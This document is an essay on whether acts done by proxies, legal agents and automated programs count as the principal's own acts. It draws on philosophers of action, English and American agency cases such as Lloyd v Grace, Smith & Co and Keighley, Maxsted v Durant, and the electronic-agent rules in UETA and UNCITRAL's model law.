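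Ludwig's main example is a spokesperson. A group appoints her and gives her a message, and the audience knows about the arrangement. When she speaks the words in her role, they count as the group's announcement and commit the group to what she said. Ludwig distinguishes her act from the group's, although we use the word "announce" for both. Her act is to utter the words, which is the last step in something the group is doing.

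The arrangement depends on the intentions of everyone involved. The members of the group have to authorise the spokesperson, and in the simplest case they also agree on the message, so they share an intention to announce it. The audience has to accept the arrangement and be able to recognise that she is speaking as the spokesperson. She has to accept the role and act in it on purpose. According to Ludwig, everything that a proxy does as a proxy is *essentially intentional*, meaning that nobody can do it by accident. Searching for lost keys is also essentially intentional, since someone who wanders around a room and happens to find them was not searching for them.

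According to Ludwig, the principal's intentions can be less specific when the proxy has more freedom. If a man gives an investment manager power of attorney and tells her to use her judgement, he has bought any shares she buys in his name. He is intentionally handling his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy those particular shares, and he may never have heard of the company. Similarly, if a club lets its president hire staff and the president hires John Smith, the club has hired him, although the members had no intentions about him. In both examples the proxy intends the particular act, and Ludwig does not consider cases in which nobody does.

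The bidder can satisfy these conditions, because Ludwig allows a proxy to appoint further proxies. The firm acts for the client, the bidder acts for the firm, and he has accepted the job of bidding for whoever the client is. A difficulty arises if the auctioneer, who is the audience here, thinks the bidder is buying for himself and so doesn't know about the arrangement. But people often buy through somebody else to stay anonymous, and it would be strange if this worked only when they told the seller. The audience's knowledge probably matters more for announcements, which depend on listeners knowing who is speaking, than for purchases.

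A program without intentions can have a status function, as the royal seal does, although it cannot hold a status role. A letter under the king's seal is the king's letter because everyone accepts the seal as a sign of his will, even though the seal intends nothing. If a shopper and a merchant likewise accepted that a message from the shopper's program, with the right signature, counts as her order, the order would be hers even though the program was not her proxy.

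Ludwig holds that people can give a status function to a whole type of thing in advance. For example, every bill that the mint prints to an authorised pattern is money, and nobody has to consider each bill separately. He could use this to answer the objection that a person has to press the seal onto each letter, whereas nobody decides to send each of the program's messages.

### Two events

Garcia-Godinez builds on this account and distinguishes proxies from objects more sharply. He holds that a proxy action consists of two events, an authorisation and an execution. When a landlord sells his house through an estate agent, he intentionally instructs the agent to sell it, and the agent intentionally does so. The landlord is the author of the sale as long as the agent stays within the *proxy power*, the power the authorisation transferred to her.

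A power in this sense is more than a permission. A farmer who permits a neighbour to cross his field has removed a restriction on her, but she still cannot sell the field. If he gives her a power to sell it, she can change what he owns.

People can transfer only powers that they have, and nobody has the power to commit a crime, so nobody can authorise one. In Garcia-Godinez's example, someone orders Brian to kill Scott, and Brian does. Garcia-Godinez considers it loose talk to say that the person who gave the order killed Scott by proxy. A mafia boss can "authorise" a hitman only in the sense that one player in a board game can authorise another to buy a country for him, without the first player owning a country outside the game.

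This avoids Hobbes's conclusion that an obedient actor has done nothing wrong. But it also means that the man who gave the order has no special connection to the killing through proxy action. Garcia-Godinez calls such cases delegation, meaning that someone assigns a task through a chain of command or by coercion. This label explains little about how the person who assigns the task is connected to the act.

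Garcia-Godinez is less clear about whether a proxy must intend to act *for the principal*. He does not list this as a separate condition. He says that the principal and the proxy both intend the authorised action, which could mean merely that the landlord and the estate agent both intend the house to be sold. But he also says that the relationship requires agreement, and that the proxy acts with the aim of exercising the power she was given. She could not have that aim without knowing that she was acting for somebody.

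Suppose a company's board authorises its press officer to announce a merger. Before he learns of the decision, he hears a rumour about the merger and announces it in the company's name on his own initiative. His words match what the board authorised, but only by coincidence. He cannot be exercising a power he does not know he has, so it seems that, on Garcia-Godinez's view, the company has not announced the merger through him. Aquinas similarly said of ministers that the work has to proceed from the intention.

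However, the proxy does not have to know *which* principal he serves. The bidder can intend to buy the painting for "the firm's client" and leave it to the firm to know who that is. Billot's pagan did much the same when he intended to do whatever Christians do. Garcia-Godinez also allows chains of proxies, as when a trade union lets its steward hire consultants to carry out surveys.

Intending to act for the principal is not enough either. Garcia-Godinez describes a spokesperson who reveals the price of a new product, not knowing that her company has withdrawn her authority to do so. She means to speak for the company and believes she is authorized to, but the company can argue that she acted outside her authority.

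The program fails at the execution, because nobody performs it intentionally. Someone has authorised something, but there is no proxy action. Garcia-Godinez mentions AI once, in an example where a company hires a firm to install an AI system and the system then breaks data-protection rules. The proxy is the firm, not the system.

### Standing in for someone and standing up for them

Edlich and Vandieken (2022), in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, deny that acting on someone's behalf always requires authorisation. They first distinguish it from acting for someone's sake, which depends on motive. Sally drops her pencil, and John picks it up because he is kind. On another occasion, Chris picks it up because he is about to ask her for a favour. Both benefit Sally, but only John acts for her sake. Neither acts on her behalf in Edlich and Vandieken's sense, because picking up a pencil requires no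 right of Sally's.

Some philosophers use "acting on another person's behalf" to mean doing an act when the standing to do it comes from the other person's claims, duties or powers. A lawyer can therefore act on behalf of a client she dislikes, even when the act is against the client's interests.

Edlich and Vandieken distinguish two ways of acting on someone's behalf. In *representation*, the doer takes the other person's place. If a voter transfers her vote to a proxy, the proxy can cast it and she no longer can. In *support*, the doer helps the other person without taking their place. Suppose Dominique leaves her laptop in a seminar room and Peter tries to steal it. Her fellow students tell him to leave it alone, and when she comes back, one of them demands that he apologise to her. The students are relying on Dominique's claim to the laptop, but she can still make the same demand herself,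 and they could not accept the apology for her.

Supporters do not need anyone's consent. In another example, a man on the metro makes a racist remark to Sarah, who pretends not to notice. Kyle confronts him, although he suspects that Sarah would rather let it pass. Edlich and Vandieken hold that Kyle acts on her behalf whether or not he ought to have spoken.

Edlich and Vandieken's definition of representation seems too strict for purchases. A woman who has told a program to buy shoes can still go out and buy a pair herself, so the program has not taken her place. They accept in a footnote that representatives replace people to different degrees. But if slight replacement is enough, replacement is a poor way to tell representatives from supporters. It might be better to ask whom the act binds. A contract that a lawyer signs for her client binds the client, but nothing the students say to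 Peter binds Dominique.

Representation has to be legitimate under the norms that govern it, but it does not always need the consent of the person represented. Parents, for example, can speak for their young children. Ludwig discusses a similar case, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's property. He says the guardian acts in the child's name but is not the child's proxy, because the child has not authorised her. People say that a man sold his house when his attorney sold it for him, but nobody says that a child sold her shares when her guardian sold them.

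These views are compatible, and together they show that doing something on someone's behalf does not by itself make it that person's act. The guardian makes the sale on the child's behalf, but the sale is not the child's act. The same is true of the students' protest on Dominique's behalf.

A supporter does not have to know whom he is supporting. A student who had never met Dominique could still tell Peter to leave the laptop for its owner. An alarm that goes off when Peter picks up the laptop might protect it better than the students would, but it does not demand anything of Peter or stand up for anyone. Nobody asked the students to speak, so their protest is connected to the owner only because they understand the laptop to be hers and mean to defend her claim. A supporter without intentions would therefore have no such connection to her.

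Representation is less clear. A machine that casts an absent member's vote exactly as she instructed seems to use her power to vote. Edlich and Vandieken write of a doer "acting on" another person's powers, but do not discuss whether something without intentions could do this. The machine can act on her power if that means only producing the effect the power allows, but not if it means treating the power as a reason.

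### Someone else's purpose

A person often acts for a purpose that only somebody else has. When a passenger tells a driver to turn left, the driver may do so without knowing where they are going or why, and the purpose of the turn is the passenger's. In *Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology* (2021), Lusson calls such actions vicarious. On Lusson's account, someone acts vicariously when she responds to another person's demand and that person knew the demand was likely to succeed. Lusson argues that this explains how an act can have a purpose that is not the doer's.

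Story goes further in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, arguing that when one person's intentions and reasons guide and sustain what another does, some of the second person's actions are attributable to both of them. He thinks there is no sharp line in such cases between what each has done.

Neither Lusson nor Story makes authorisation part of the explanation, so both can say more than Garcia-Godinez about the order to kill Scott. If Brian killed Scott because he was told to, and the man who gave the order knew Brian would probably obey, the killing was vicarious and served that man's purpose.

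But the purpose of an act does not always show whose act it is. Suppose that a customer demands a coat at half price, confident that the shop assistant will give in, and the assistant agrees. The sale is vicarious on Lusson's definition, because the assistant is responding to a demand that the customer knew was likely to work. Yet the shop sold the coat, because the assistant had the authority to sell it on the shop's behalf. The customer's purpose explains why the assistant lowered the price but not whose sale it was, so an account of attribution needs to include authority.

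Lusson's definition allows for a doer who does not know whom he serves. Only the person making the demand needs the knowledge it requires, so the driver could be following directions from a stranger over a radio. The definition is harder to apply to a self-driving car. The car's left turn has the passenger's purpose, but so does the turn of a steering wheel, which can be explained without a theory of vicarious action. The theory concerns cases where a person with purposes of her own takes on somebody else's.

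### Acting through someone and using something

Ludwig notes that some verbs apply only if nobody else's action comes between a person and the result. A man cannot butter his bread by having someone else butter it, but he can butter it with a knife. This is why Jones, in Davidson's example, did not shoot Clifford by getting Smith to do it, though he would have shot Clifford if he had fired a gun by remote control. Another person's will between the principal and the result rules out some descriptions of what the principal did, but a tool does not. Garcia-Godinez marks the difference with prepositions. A principal acts *through* a proxy, but someone who uses a map to show a friend where he lives does so *by means of* the map.

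If the woman schedules an email at bedtime to order the shoes at three in the morning, she has ordered them by means of the email. If a friend stays up to watch the price and places the order, she has ordered them through her friend. A program that buys one particular pair when its price falls below $100 looks much like the email.

A program that picks the shoes itself seems more like the friend, because it makes a choice the woman left open. But the distinction between *through* and *by means of* depends on whether the intermediary has a will, not on how much it is left to decide. If the program intends nothing, it is still a tool, however many pairs it compares. This is awkward, because the woman may care a great deal about how much the program decides and very little about whether it has a will.

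### The case for leaving the doer's intention out

In the cases of the guardian and the program, whether the act belongs to the person it was done for depends on whether that person authorised it. The guardian intends to act for the child but lacks the child's authorisation, so the child has not sold any shares. The program intends nothing, but it has the woman's authorisation in a loose sense, and most people would say that she bought the shoes.

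Garcia-Godinez's example of a company spokesperson also suggests that whose act it is depends on authorisation rather than on the doer's attitude. If the company withdraws her authority to reveal a product's price, her announcement of it may no longer be the company's, even though her intentions have not changed. If she keeps her authority but comes to despise the product, the announcement is still the company's.

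This argument shows that many of the spokesperson's attitudes are irrelevant. It doesn't show that her intention to speak is irrelevant, because she has that intention in every version. Billot's argument about ministers had the same weakness.

An automated railway announcement is an example without any such doer. A computer puts together recorded words from timetable data, and the station loudspeakers announce that the 8.15 is cancelled. Nobody at the railway company chose that sentence or knew that the passengers were about to hear it. The passengers rightly take it to be the company's announcement, because the company set up the system to make announcements and wants people to rely on them. The company could not reasonably use the fact that the voice did not mean anything to claim later that it had announced nothing.

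Ludwig's example of the investor shows that a principal does not have to intend the particular act, and the example of the railway company shows that in some cases nobody does. For an announcement to be the company's, it is enough that the company intended to make announcements of this kind and that passengers accept what comes out of the loudspeakers as its announcements.

The woman's authorisation likewise covers one pair of shoes, not the forty that a faulty program might order.

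### The case for keeping it

Someone who agrees with Garcia-Godinez can accept all of this about the railway station. The company made the announcement by means of a computer and some loudspeakers. The company was the only party that acted, so one party's act did not become another's. The example shows that companies can use tools, but it does not show that a tool can be a proxy.

A proxy can use her authority, exceed it or refuse it. A spokesperson who announces something she was told to keep secret has exceeded her authority, whereas a loudspeaker that plays the wrong train announcement is just malfunctioning. Exceeding an authority seems to require a doer who could have understood its limits and kept to them.

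If the program is the woman's tool, she seems to have ordered all forty pairs of shoes by accident, just as a man whose hammer slips and breaks a window cannot say that the hammer went beyond its instructions. If the program were her proxy, it would have had authority to buy only one pair, and the other thirty-nine would not be her purchase. Anyone who calls the program a tool because it has no intentions therefore needs another way to limit what she has bought.

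On Ludwig's account of status functions, the limits can belong to the arrangement between the woman and the merchant. If they have both accepted that only an order for one pair under $100 counts as hers, a message asking for forty pairs is not her order, just as a bill printed outside the mint is not money. Neither the program nor the printing press has to understand the limit, but the merchant does have to know what it is. Hobbes would say that a merchant who did not check took the risk, but he was writing about people who deal with an actor, and it is not obvious that his warning applies to someone who receives a message from a faulty tool.

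Another argument for requiring the doer's intention appeals to discretion. The investment manager chose particular shares for reasons, and her client can ask what they were. If a program without intentions picks a pair of shoes from among hundreds, nobody has chosen that pair for a reason, so it may seem odd to call the choice the woman's. However, people sometimes leave a choice to a process that doesn't involve reasons. A club that draws lots for its treasurer has still picked one, although nobody chose that person for a reason. The woman can likewise make the program's result her own by deciding beforehand to accept it. She has then bought the shoes, even if she regrets using such a method.

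Some acts are hard to treat this way because someone has to mean them. Edlich and Vandieken describe Laura, who pushes her neighbour Alfred on the stairs. Laura's partner, Trish, tells him, "I am so sorry." If the couple have an understanding that they may speak for each other, Trish can apologise on Laura's behalf. Laura could also record an apology and have a machine play it to Alfred, and it would still be hers if she meant it. But if a machine said "I am so sorry" without any instruction from Laura, and she felt no regret, it is hard to see how anyone would have apologised, because the machine cannot mean the words for her.

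### A dispute about a word?

Both sides can agree that the woman bought one pair of shoes and that the railway company announced a cancellation. They disagree about whether the program and the loudspeakers did these things *on behalf of* anyone. This part of the dispute is largely about words. English speakers use "on behalf of" for lawyers, protesters and people who collect money for charity, and Edlich and Vandieken had to set some of these uses aside to define the phrase. Garcia-Godinez has good reasons to reserve "proxy" for a doer who can accept an obligation, but the woman owns the shoes whether or not the program is also called a proxy.

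Whether people call a program a proxy or a tool matters if they draw conclusions from the word. On Garcia-Godinez's account, a principal and a proxy can share blame because each took part intentionally and can be asked for reasons, so calling a program a proxy may suggest that it can share the blame too. Calling it a tool can suggest that its user controlled every result, which is not true if the program picks the shoes.

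Philosophers also disagree about attribution when the principal has not authorised anything. Suppose a pipe bursts in a man's kitchen while he is away, and his neighbour calls a plumber in his name. He has not hired the plumber, because he never gave her the power to do so, but she was trying to act for him, much as Kyle was trying to act for Sarah. Now suppose instead that a program in her house detects the water and, because of a fault in its address book, sends the plumber a request in the man's name. Again he has not hired the plumber, but this time nobody was trying to act for him, and only the name on the request connects it to him.

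## When does the law treat a human agent's act as the principal's?

When the man with the burst pipe comes home, he can adopt the contract his neighbour made with a plumber in his name, and it will bind him as if he had authorised it from the start. Lawyers call this *ratification*. English and American courts have several other ways of treating one person's act as another's, or of making one person pay for what another did, and each has a different requirement for the doer's state of mind.

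In law, an *agent* is a person with power to act for a principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. The institute's members are judges, lawyers and scholars who summarise case law, and courts often follow their summaries but don't have to. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship in which two people have each shown that they agree to one acting on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

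### Actual authority

An agent has *actual authority* if he reasonably believes, because of what the principal has said or done towards him, that the principal wants him to do the act. The clerk has it when she orders the two hundred chairs her manager asked for. Her authority depends only on her belief about what the company wants, so she has it even if she hopes the company goes bankrupt.

The agent's reasonable understanding also takes priority over what the principal privately meant. If the manager wrote "200" when he meant "20", the clerk has authority to order 200 if she could reasonably read his note that way. The rabbis reached a similar result for the householder who said "window" when he meant "chest".

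For the same reason, a principal cannot take authority away in secret. Garcia-Godinez thought a company could argue that its spokesperson had lost her authority without knowing it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, that argument would fail, because a principal's revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Even if an individual principal dies, the agent generally keeps her authority until she has notice of the death.

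English judges have sometimes accepted that an agent's authority can end without his knowledge, and have protected the other party by holding the agent liable instead. legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party* reprints a judgment in which the judge concluded that anyone who claims to act for a principal implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so. If his authority has ended, he has broken that promise and must compensate the other party, even if he honestly believed he still had it.

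### Mrs Lloyd's cottages

*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that the doer has authority to act for the principal, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The doer's own beliefs and purposes are irrelevant. The doer does not have to be an agent, since the American Law Institute's definition covers "an agent or other actor". Apparent authority can also continue after actual authority has ended.

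*Lloyd v. Grace, Smith, & Co* (1912), decided by the House of Lords, is a well-known English case on the irrelevance of an agent's purposes. Emily Lloyd, a widow, owned two cottages and was owed £450 on a mortgage. In January 1910 she went to a firm of solicitors in Liverpool because she wanted a better return on her property. Sandles, the firm's managing clerk, advised her to sell the cottages and call in the loan, and gave her two documents to sign. She signed them without reading them because she assumed that the sale required them, but they transferred the cottages and the mortgage to Sandles. He used the mortgage money to pay off a debt and pledged the cottages to a bank he owed money to.

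The Court of Appeal decided that Frederick Smith, the firm's only member, was not liable because he had known nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it. It relied on an 1867 judgment, in which the judge wrote that a master answers for wrongs that his servant commits in his service and "for the master's benefit". The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Macnaghten explained that the earlier judge had mentioned benefit because the employer in that case had benefited, not because benefit was always necessary. Lord Loreburn pointed out that nearly every rogue intends to keep the proceeds. Lord Shaw thought it unsound to let a principal escape liability through an investigation of the agent's "private motives".

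The judges based their decision mainly on who should bear the loss. Smith had put Sandles in charge of the firm's property work, and Mrs Lloyd had no way of knowing his exact position. Macnaghten added that an employer can insure against a clerk's dishonesty. Lord Halsbury cited a much older case in which a merchant's overseas agent had cheated a buyer of silk. The judge there reasoned that, since somebody had to lose, it should be the person who trusted the cheat and not a stranger.

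Although Sandles's purpose did not matter, the way he presented himself did. He had let the firm's other clerks think that Mrs Lloyd was a friend visiting him privately, and Smith argued that the affair was a private deal between the two. But the jury found that Sandles had claimed to be acting as the firm's manager and that Mrs Lloyd had believed she was dealing with the firm. If he had openly offered to buy the cottages for himself, Smith would have had a much better defence. Catharinus similarly judged the priest who secretly refuses to baptise by how he presents himself.

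The case is clearer about accountability than about attribution. The firm took Mrs Lloyd's instructions through Sandles. Smith also had to pay for the fraud, and Macnaghten approved an earlier judge's statement that an innocent principal is liable in a civil court as if the fraud were his own. But nobody suggested that Smith had actually deceived Mrs Lloyd, and the judge in the silk case had said that the merchant was not criminally liable.

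### Wheat above the limit

Ratification lets a principal authorise an act after the agent has done it. In an Irish case that legalguide.ie reprints, two brothers asked an estate agent called Byrne to find a buyer for their farm at £25,000. He had authority only to pass on offers, but in October 1972 he signed a contract of sale on their behalf. When he telephoned to say he had sold the farm, one brother replied that he was well satisfied. Both sides in the later lawsuit accepted that the contract did not bind the brothers when Byrne signed it, but that if they had ratified it, it bound them from that day.

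Byrne had said that he was signing for the brothers. The leading case on an agent who does not say he is acting for someone else is the House of Lords' *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v Durant* (1901). *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989) describes the facts. Keighley, Maxsted & Co authorised Roberts to buy wheat at a specified price. Roberts could not find any at that price, so he agreed to pay Durant more. He meant to buy the wheat for the company, but he signed the contract in his own name and did not mention a principal. When he told the company, it accepted the deal and instructed him to arrange delivery. Then the price of wheat fell, and Durant learned that the sale would not go ahead. Durant sold the wheat for less and sued the company for the difference.

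The trial judge ruled for the company because Roberts had not claimed to be acting for anyone. The Court of Appeal disagreed, relying on two established rules. Under the first, if Roberts had kept to the specified price, the company and Durant could have sued each other on the contract, even though the company was an *undisclosed principal*, meaning that Durant did not know it was involved. The second rule is that ratification is equivalent to a prior command. If both rules are right, it should not matter that the company approved the contract late.

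All eight judges in the House of Lords rejected this argument, each giving his own reasons. One said that an agency that already exists and can be proved is very different from "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor", which he can act on or abandon as he pleases. The digest *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* and a later judgment credit these words to Lord Shand, but Rochvarg credits them to Lord Davey. In Rochvarg's account, Shand objected that ratification would let one party to a contract choose whether it was his alone, because of what he had privately been thinking. Lord Brampton feared that merchants would have to learn the "doubtful science of thought-reading". Lord Robertson argued that ratification makes sense only if the person who ratifies already appeared to be a party to the contract.

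Rochvarg thinks the judges were wrong and that undisclosed principals should be able to ratify. The law already lets them enforce authorised contracts against people who did not expect to deal with them, so the other party's surprise is a poor reason for treating unauthorised contracts differently. He also points out that lawyers now use the rule to stop principals from claiming contracts, although it comes from a case in which the principal was trying to escape one. The judges did not ask whether this difference mattered, but it probably should have, because Durant was the person whom a secret intention might have misled, and he wanted the company to be bound. He still had a contract with Roberts, but the rule prevented him from suing a company that had agreed to the purchase.

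Rochvarg also draws on an older theory that undisclosed principals are liable because anyone who takes the benefit of a contract should also bear its burdens. This would support ratification if a principal had accepted the goods, but he concedes that it does not explain liability before delivery, and Keighley had not yet received any wheat. Most American courts have followed the English rule, with a few exceptions, including a 1933 Massachusetts decision.

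The judges' reasonable worry about proof does not justify such a broad rule. Suppose Roberts had written to the company before he signed, saying that he was about to exceed the limit on its behalf. His letter would have been good evidence of his intention, but the company still could not have ratified the contract. In the High Court case *MSH Ltd v HCS Ltd* (2025), Mr Justice Foxton had to follow the rule, but he noted that, according to a leading textbook, it is less compelling when the agent did intend to act for the principal and only got the necessary approval too late.

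That case shows how much can depend on timing. A company called CTW had agreed in its own name to buy Colombian coke, a fuel, and a trading house called HCS claimed to be the real buyer. Foxton found that CTW had intended to buy for HCS, partly because HCS was providing the money. But since HCS could not ratify, it also had to show that it had approved the purchase by 28 September 2020, when the contract became binding. CTW's trader was still messaging HCS for its "OK on payment" on 12 October, but Foxton concluded that HCS had probably approved the purchase by 28 September, partly because the two companies normally did business that way.

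### What counts as intending to act for someone

English courts say that the agent of an undisclosed principal must intend to act on the principal's behalf. In *The Magellan Spirit* (2016), which legalguide.ie quotes at length, Mr Justice Leggatt held that the agent's private thoughts do not decide whether this requirement is met. Fransen had signed a contract to charter a ship for his company, Mansel. The shipowner claimed that Mansel had been acting for another company. Fransen testified that he had not intended this, and the other company's lawyer argued that his evidence settled the case.

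Leggatt replied that Fransen's state of mind was irrelevant. The court had to ask whether Mansel had communicated to the other company an intention to contract on its behalf. He repeated a judge's remark from 1477 that a man's thought cannot be tried, because even the Devil does not know what people think. In *Berge Bulk Shipping PTE Ltd v Taumata Plantations Limited & Ors* (2025), the Court of Appeal also said that courts decide from words and conduct whether people have consented to an agency. People can therefore be principal and agent without realising it, and even while denying it, if what they have agreed to amounts in law to that relationship.

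In English law, someone can act on another's behalf without thinking of it in those terms, but he does have to agree to something. In the *Berge Bulk* case, a shipowner tried to hold three timber exporters liable for promises that a shipping company had made in its own name before it became insolvent. The exporters' agreements expressly called one firm their agent, but not the shipping company, which was supposed to take on the risks of chartering ships. The Court of Appeal decided that the shipowner did not have a good enough case that the shipping company had been acting for the exporters.

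### Serving the employer

The rules so far mostly concern agreements. When an employee injures a stranger, there is usually no agreement, and the stranger may not know who employs him. American courts hold the employer liable for the employee's *tort*, a civil wrong such as careless driving, if he was acting within the *scope of employment*. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employee is within that scope when he is doing assigned work or something else subject to the employer's control. He is outside it when he follows an independent course of conduct that he does not intend "to serve any purpose of the employer".

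Lawyers call this the motive test. Sandles's fraud would have failed it, because he was serving only himself. Smith had to pay because Mrs Lloyd had relied on the position Smith gave Sandles. A pedestrian hit by a van has not relied on anyone's authority, so there must be another reason to make the driver's employer pay, and the driver's purpose is supposed to provide it.

The test often leaves people without compensation when an employee attacks them. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, discusses a patient with chronic pain who alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication. Utah's Supreme Court held that the employer was not liable, because the assistant had not been doing the general kind of work he was employed to do. Geistfeld treats the question of whether an employee was doing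 that kind of work as part of the motive test, and argues that it overlooks the importance of the power the job gave the assistant over the patient.

Geistfeld's objection to the motive test begins with acts that the employer has forbidden. Suppose an employer orders its staff never to commit a tort, and an overzealous employee injures someone while trying to do his job well. The employer is liable under the motive test. He argues that agency law cannot explain this liability, since the employer did not authorise the act and had done its best to prevent it. Tort law explains it better. Employing people creates a foreseeable risk that some will be careless or too eager, and the employer is responsible for the risks it creates.

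If that is why employers are liable, there is no reason to limit their liability to wrongs by employees who mean well. Geistfeld would also make an employer liable for an employee's purely selfish wrongs if the job raised the foreseeable risk of them above the level outside work. A clinic that gives its staff control over vulnerable patients' medication might therefore be liable when a staff member assaults a patient, even if the assault served none of the clinic's purposes.

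Most American courts have rejected a broader test of foreseeability, but California courts already use one, and the House of Lords adopted a similar approach to employers' liability in 2001. One criticism of the test is that it has no natural limit. A knife company can foresee that people will cut themselves, but nobody thinks it should pay for every cut. Geistfeld's comparison with the ordinary level of risk is meant to supply a limit, but courts would still have to estimate how much a job increases a risk. The American Law Institute's drafters have defended the motive test by arguing that foreseeability is confusing and makes results harder to predict.

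Geistfeld's proposal also shifts the test from representation to accountability. The drafters think that if an employee acts only for himself, it is not "true-to-life" to treat him as representing his employer. Geistfeld can accept this, because he regards the employer and the employee as separate actors and asks only whether the employer should pay for what the employee did. His argument about accountability is good, but it gives no reason to say that the assault was the clinic's act.

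In *What's the Gig?*, Russell (2026) wants courts to rely more on the worker's intention, at least for people who find work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. Courts often decide that these workers are not employees before intention becomes relevant. In 2024 a New York court held that Uber was not liable for a crash that one of its drivers caused, because it had only incidental control over his work. Russell would skip the question of employment and hold the company liable if the worker was doing the kind of thing the job involved, was roughly within its time and place, and was acting at least partly to complete it.

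Russell accepts that intentions are hard to prove, but thinks they are easier to prove for a single delivery, because the app records what the job was and when the worker accepted it. If a driver is carrying orders for two companies when she crashes, and both deliveries partly motivated what she was doing, the companies would share the liability. This test would do little to help the patient in Utah, since an assault does not help to complete a job. Russell prefers the test to a Californian approach mainly because courts in other states are more likely to accept it.

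### A driver's detour

A florist employs a driver to deliver flowers and tells him to buy fuel only at the garage beside her shop. One afternoon he leaves his route to visit his sister in a nearby village. On the way he carelessly knocks down a cyclist, and in the village he fills up the van at a different garage.

He has no actual authority to buy that fuel, because he knows the florist does not want him to buy it there. If she had told him only to keep the tank full, he probably would have had authority, because he could reasonably have believed that she wanted the van fueled even though she did not want it in the village.

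But suppose the florist has an account at the village garage, which her drivers have used for years, and she has not told the garage about her new instruction. The driver then has apparent authority, and she has to pay for the fuel. She has to pay even if he secretly planned to siphon it into his sister's car, as long as the garage had no reason to suspect this.

If there is no account, the florist can still ratify the purchase, provided that the driver told the garage he was buying the fuel for her. Under the usual rule, as Rochvarg describes it, he would not have had to name her, as long as the garage knew he was buying for somebody else. If he bought the fuel on credit in his own name, meaning it for her van but not saying so, he is in Roberts's position. She can pay him back, but she cannot adopt his contract with the garage.

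The cyclist's claim depends on why the driver was on that road. If he had turned off to avoid a traffic jam, he would have been serving the florist, even if the route was a bad choice. But he was only going to see his sister, so the florist is not liable under the motive test. The case would be harder if he had both reasons, though partly serving the florist would normally be enough to meet the test. It would also be harder if he had hit the cyclist after leaving his sister's house, on his way to the next delivery, because a court would have to decide when he had started working again.

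A Utah court applied the test broadly to a security guard who crashed while driving to a café for lunch during a short break. The court thought that reasonable people could conclude that she was partly serving her employer, because a quick lunch let her spend more time at her post. Geistfeld objects that, on that reasoning, almost anything that keeps employees happy would serve the employer. He thinks the court should have asked whether the short breaks made the guard likely to drive more dangerously than usual. On his approach, the florist might be liable for a crash during the detour if her delivery schedule was so tight that the driver was speeding to make up time, but she would not be liable if he was just driving carelessly, as he might have on a day off.

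If the driver had been working through an app, Russell's records would show that the driver had accepted a delivery and then left the direct route, but not whether he was avoiding traffic or visiting his sister. Someone would still have to ask him or look for other evidence.

### Why the purpose sometimes matters

Courts pay most attention to whom the doer meant to serve when his visible conduct doesn't show it. A van driver on a country road may be avoiding traffic or visiting his sister, and a merchant who signs a contract in his own name may be buying for himself or for a client. The doubt usually disappears if the doer says whom he is acting for, as with De Lugo's man who buys a book for Peter.

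In an English case from 1898, summarised by legalguide.ie, the owners of a Congregational chapel had refused to sell it to a committee of Roman Catholics. Another man then agreed to buy it, on the understanding that the committee would buy it from him for £100 more. The owners objected that he was secretly the committee's agent. The judge said that their reluctance to sell to the Catholics was irrelevant if the man was buying on his own account. The Catholics would get the chapel and the sellers would see the same buyer in either case. The difference lay in the buyer's arrangement with the committee, which is also where Leggatt looked for an agent's intention.

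In employment cases, the employee's purpose also limits what the employer has to pay for. Without some limit, a company would be liable for everything its staff did in their private lives. Geistfeld's test shows that the risks of the job could set this limit instead of the employee's purpose. In contracts, the agent's reasonable belief about the principal's wishes limits actual authority, but this limit works only if the agent can understand an instruction.

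The law requires little else of an agent. Under the American Law Institute's rules, any person can ordinarily act as an agent, and the agent's legal capacity affects only what he owes to the principal or to others. A twelve-year-old boy could therefore bind a parent by buying groceries on the parent's account, although the rabbis would not have let him be a shaliach (agent). The institute's definition of agency still requires the agent to be a person. Apparent authority comes closest to making the agent's state of mind irrelevant, because it depends on what the principal did and what the third party reasonably believed.

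## How does the law treat acts done by software?

A shopping program cannot be an agent under the American Law Institute's definition because it is not a person. The running shoes it bought overnight therefore count as the woman's purchase only if some other rule makes them hers.

People were making contracts through machines long before AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), about an automatic car park, the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that a customer accepts by putting the money in. Nobody at the car park has to know that the customer exists. The owner fixed the price when he set up the machine, so we can easily find a human decision behind the contract.

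The question became harder when both sides used machines. By the 1990s companies were using electronic data interchange, in which one firm's computer sends orders to another's in a standard format. A warehouse's system might order five hundred boxes because stock was low, and the supplier's system might accept the order before anyone at either company knew about it. Lawyers usually say that a contract forms when two parties express their will to each other, and it was not obvious that either company had expressed anything about those boxes.

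### Electronic agents

The main American law on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for the states, completed it in 1999, and nearly every state has enacted it. Section 14 provides that the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the agents did or reviewed the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form a contract, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the shop's system will then complete the sale.

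The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and hold its user responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. Despite its name, it is not an agent in the American Law Institute's sense. The comments add that the intention a contract needs comes from the programming and use of the machine. The Chazon Ish thought much the same about a machine that spins thread for ritual fringes, and the idea works best for machines like that, whose operator has settled what they will do. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, but left the courts to decide what should happen then.

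Section 14 removes only the objection that no human looked at the contract. Other law still determines the contract's terms and whether someone can escape them because of a mistake.

### The person who uses the system

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but countries often do. More than 90 have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. According to the official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), the new model law covers both programs that always give the same output for the same input and programs whose output nobody can predict in a particular case.

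The drafters chose their words to avoid suggesting that software has a will. They refer to a system's "actions" but not its "decisions", and they left out the word "autonomous". In their view, an automated system is a tool, and what it produces always belongs to a person, not to the system.

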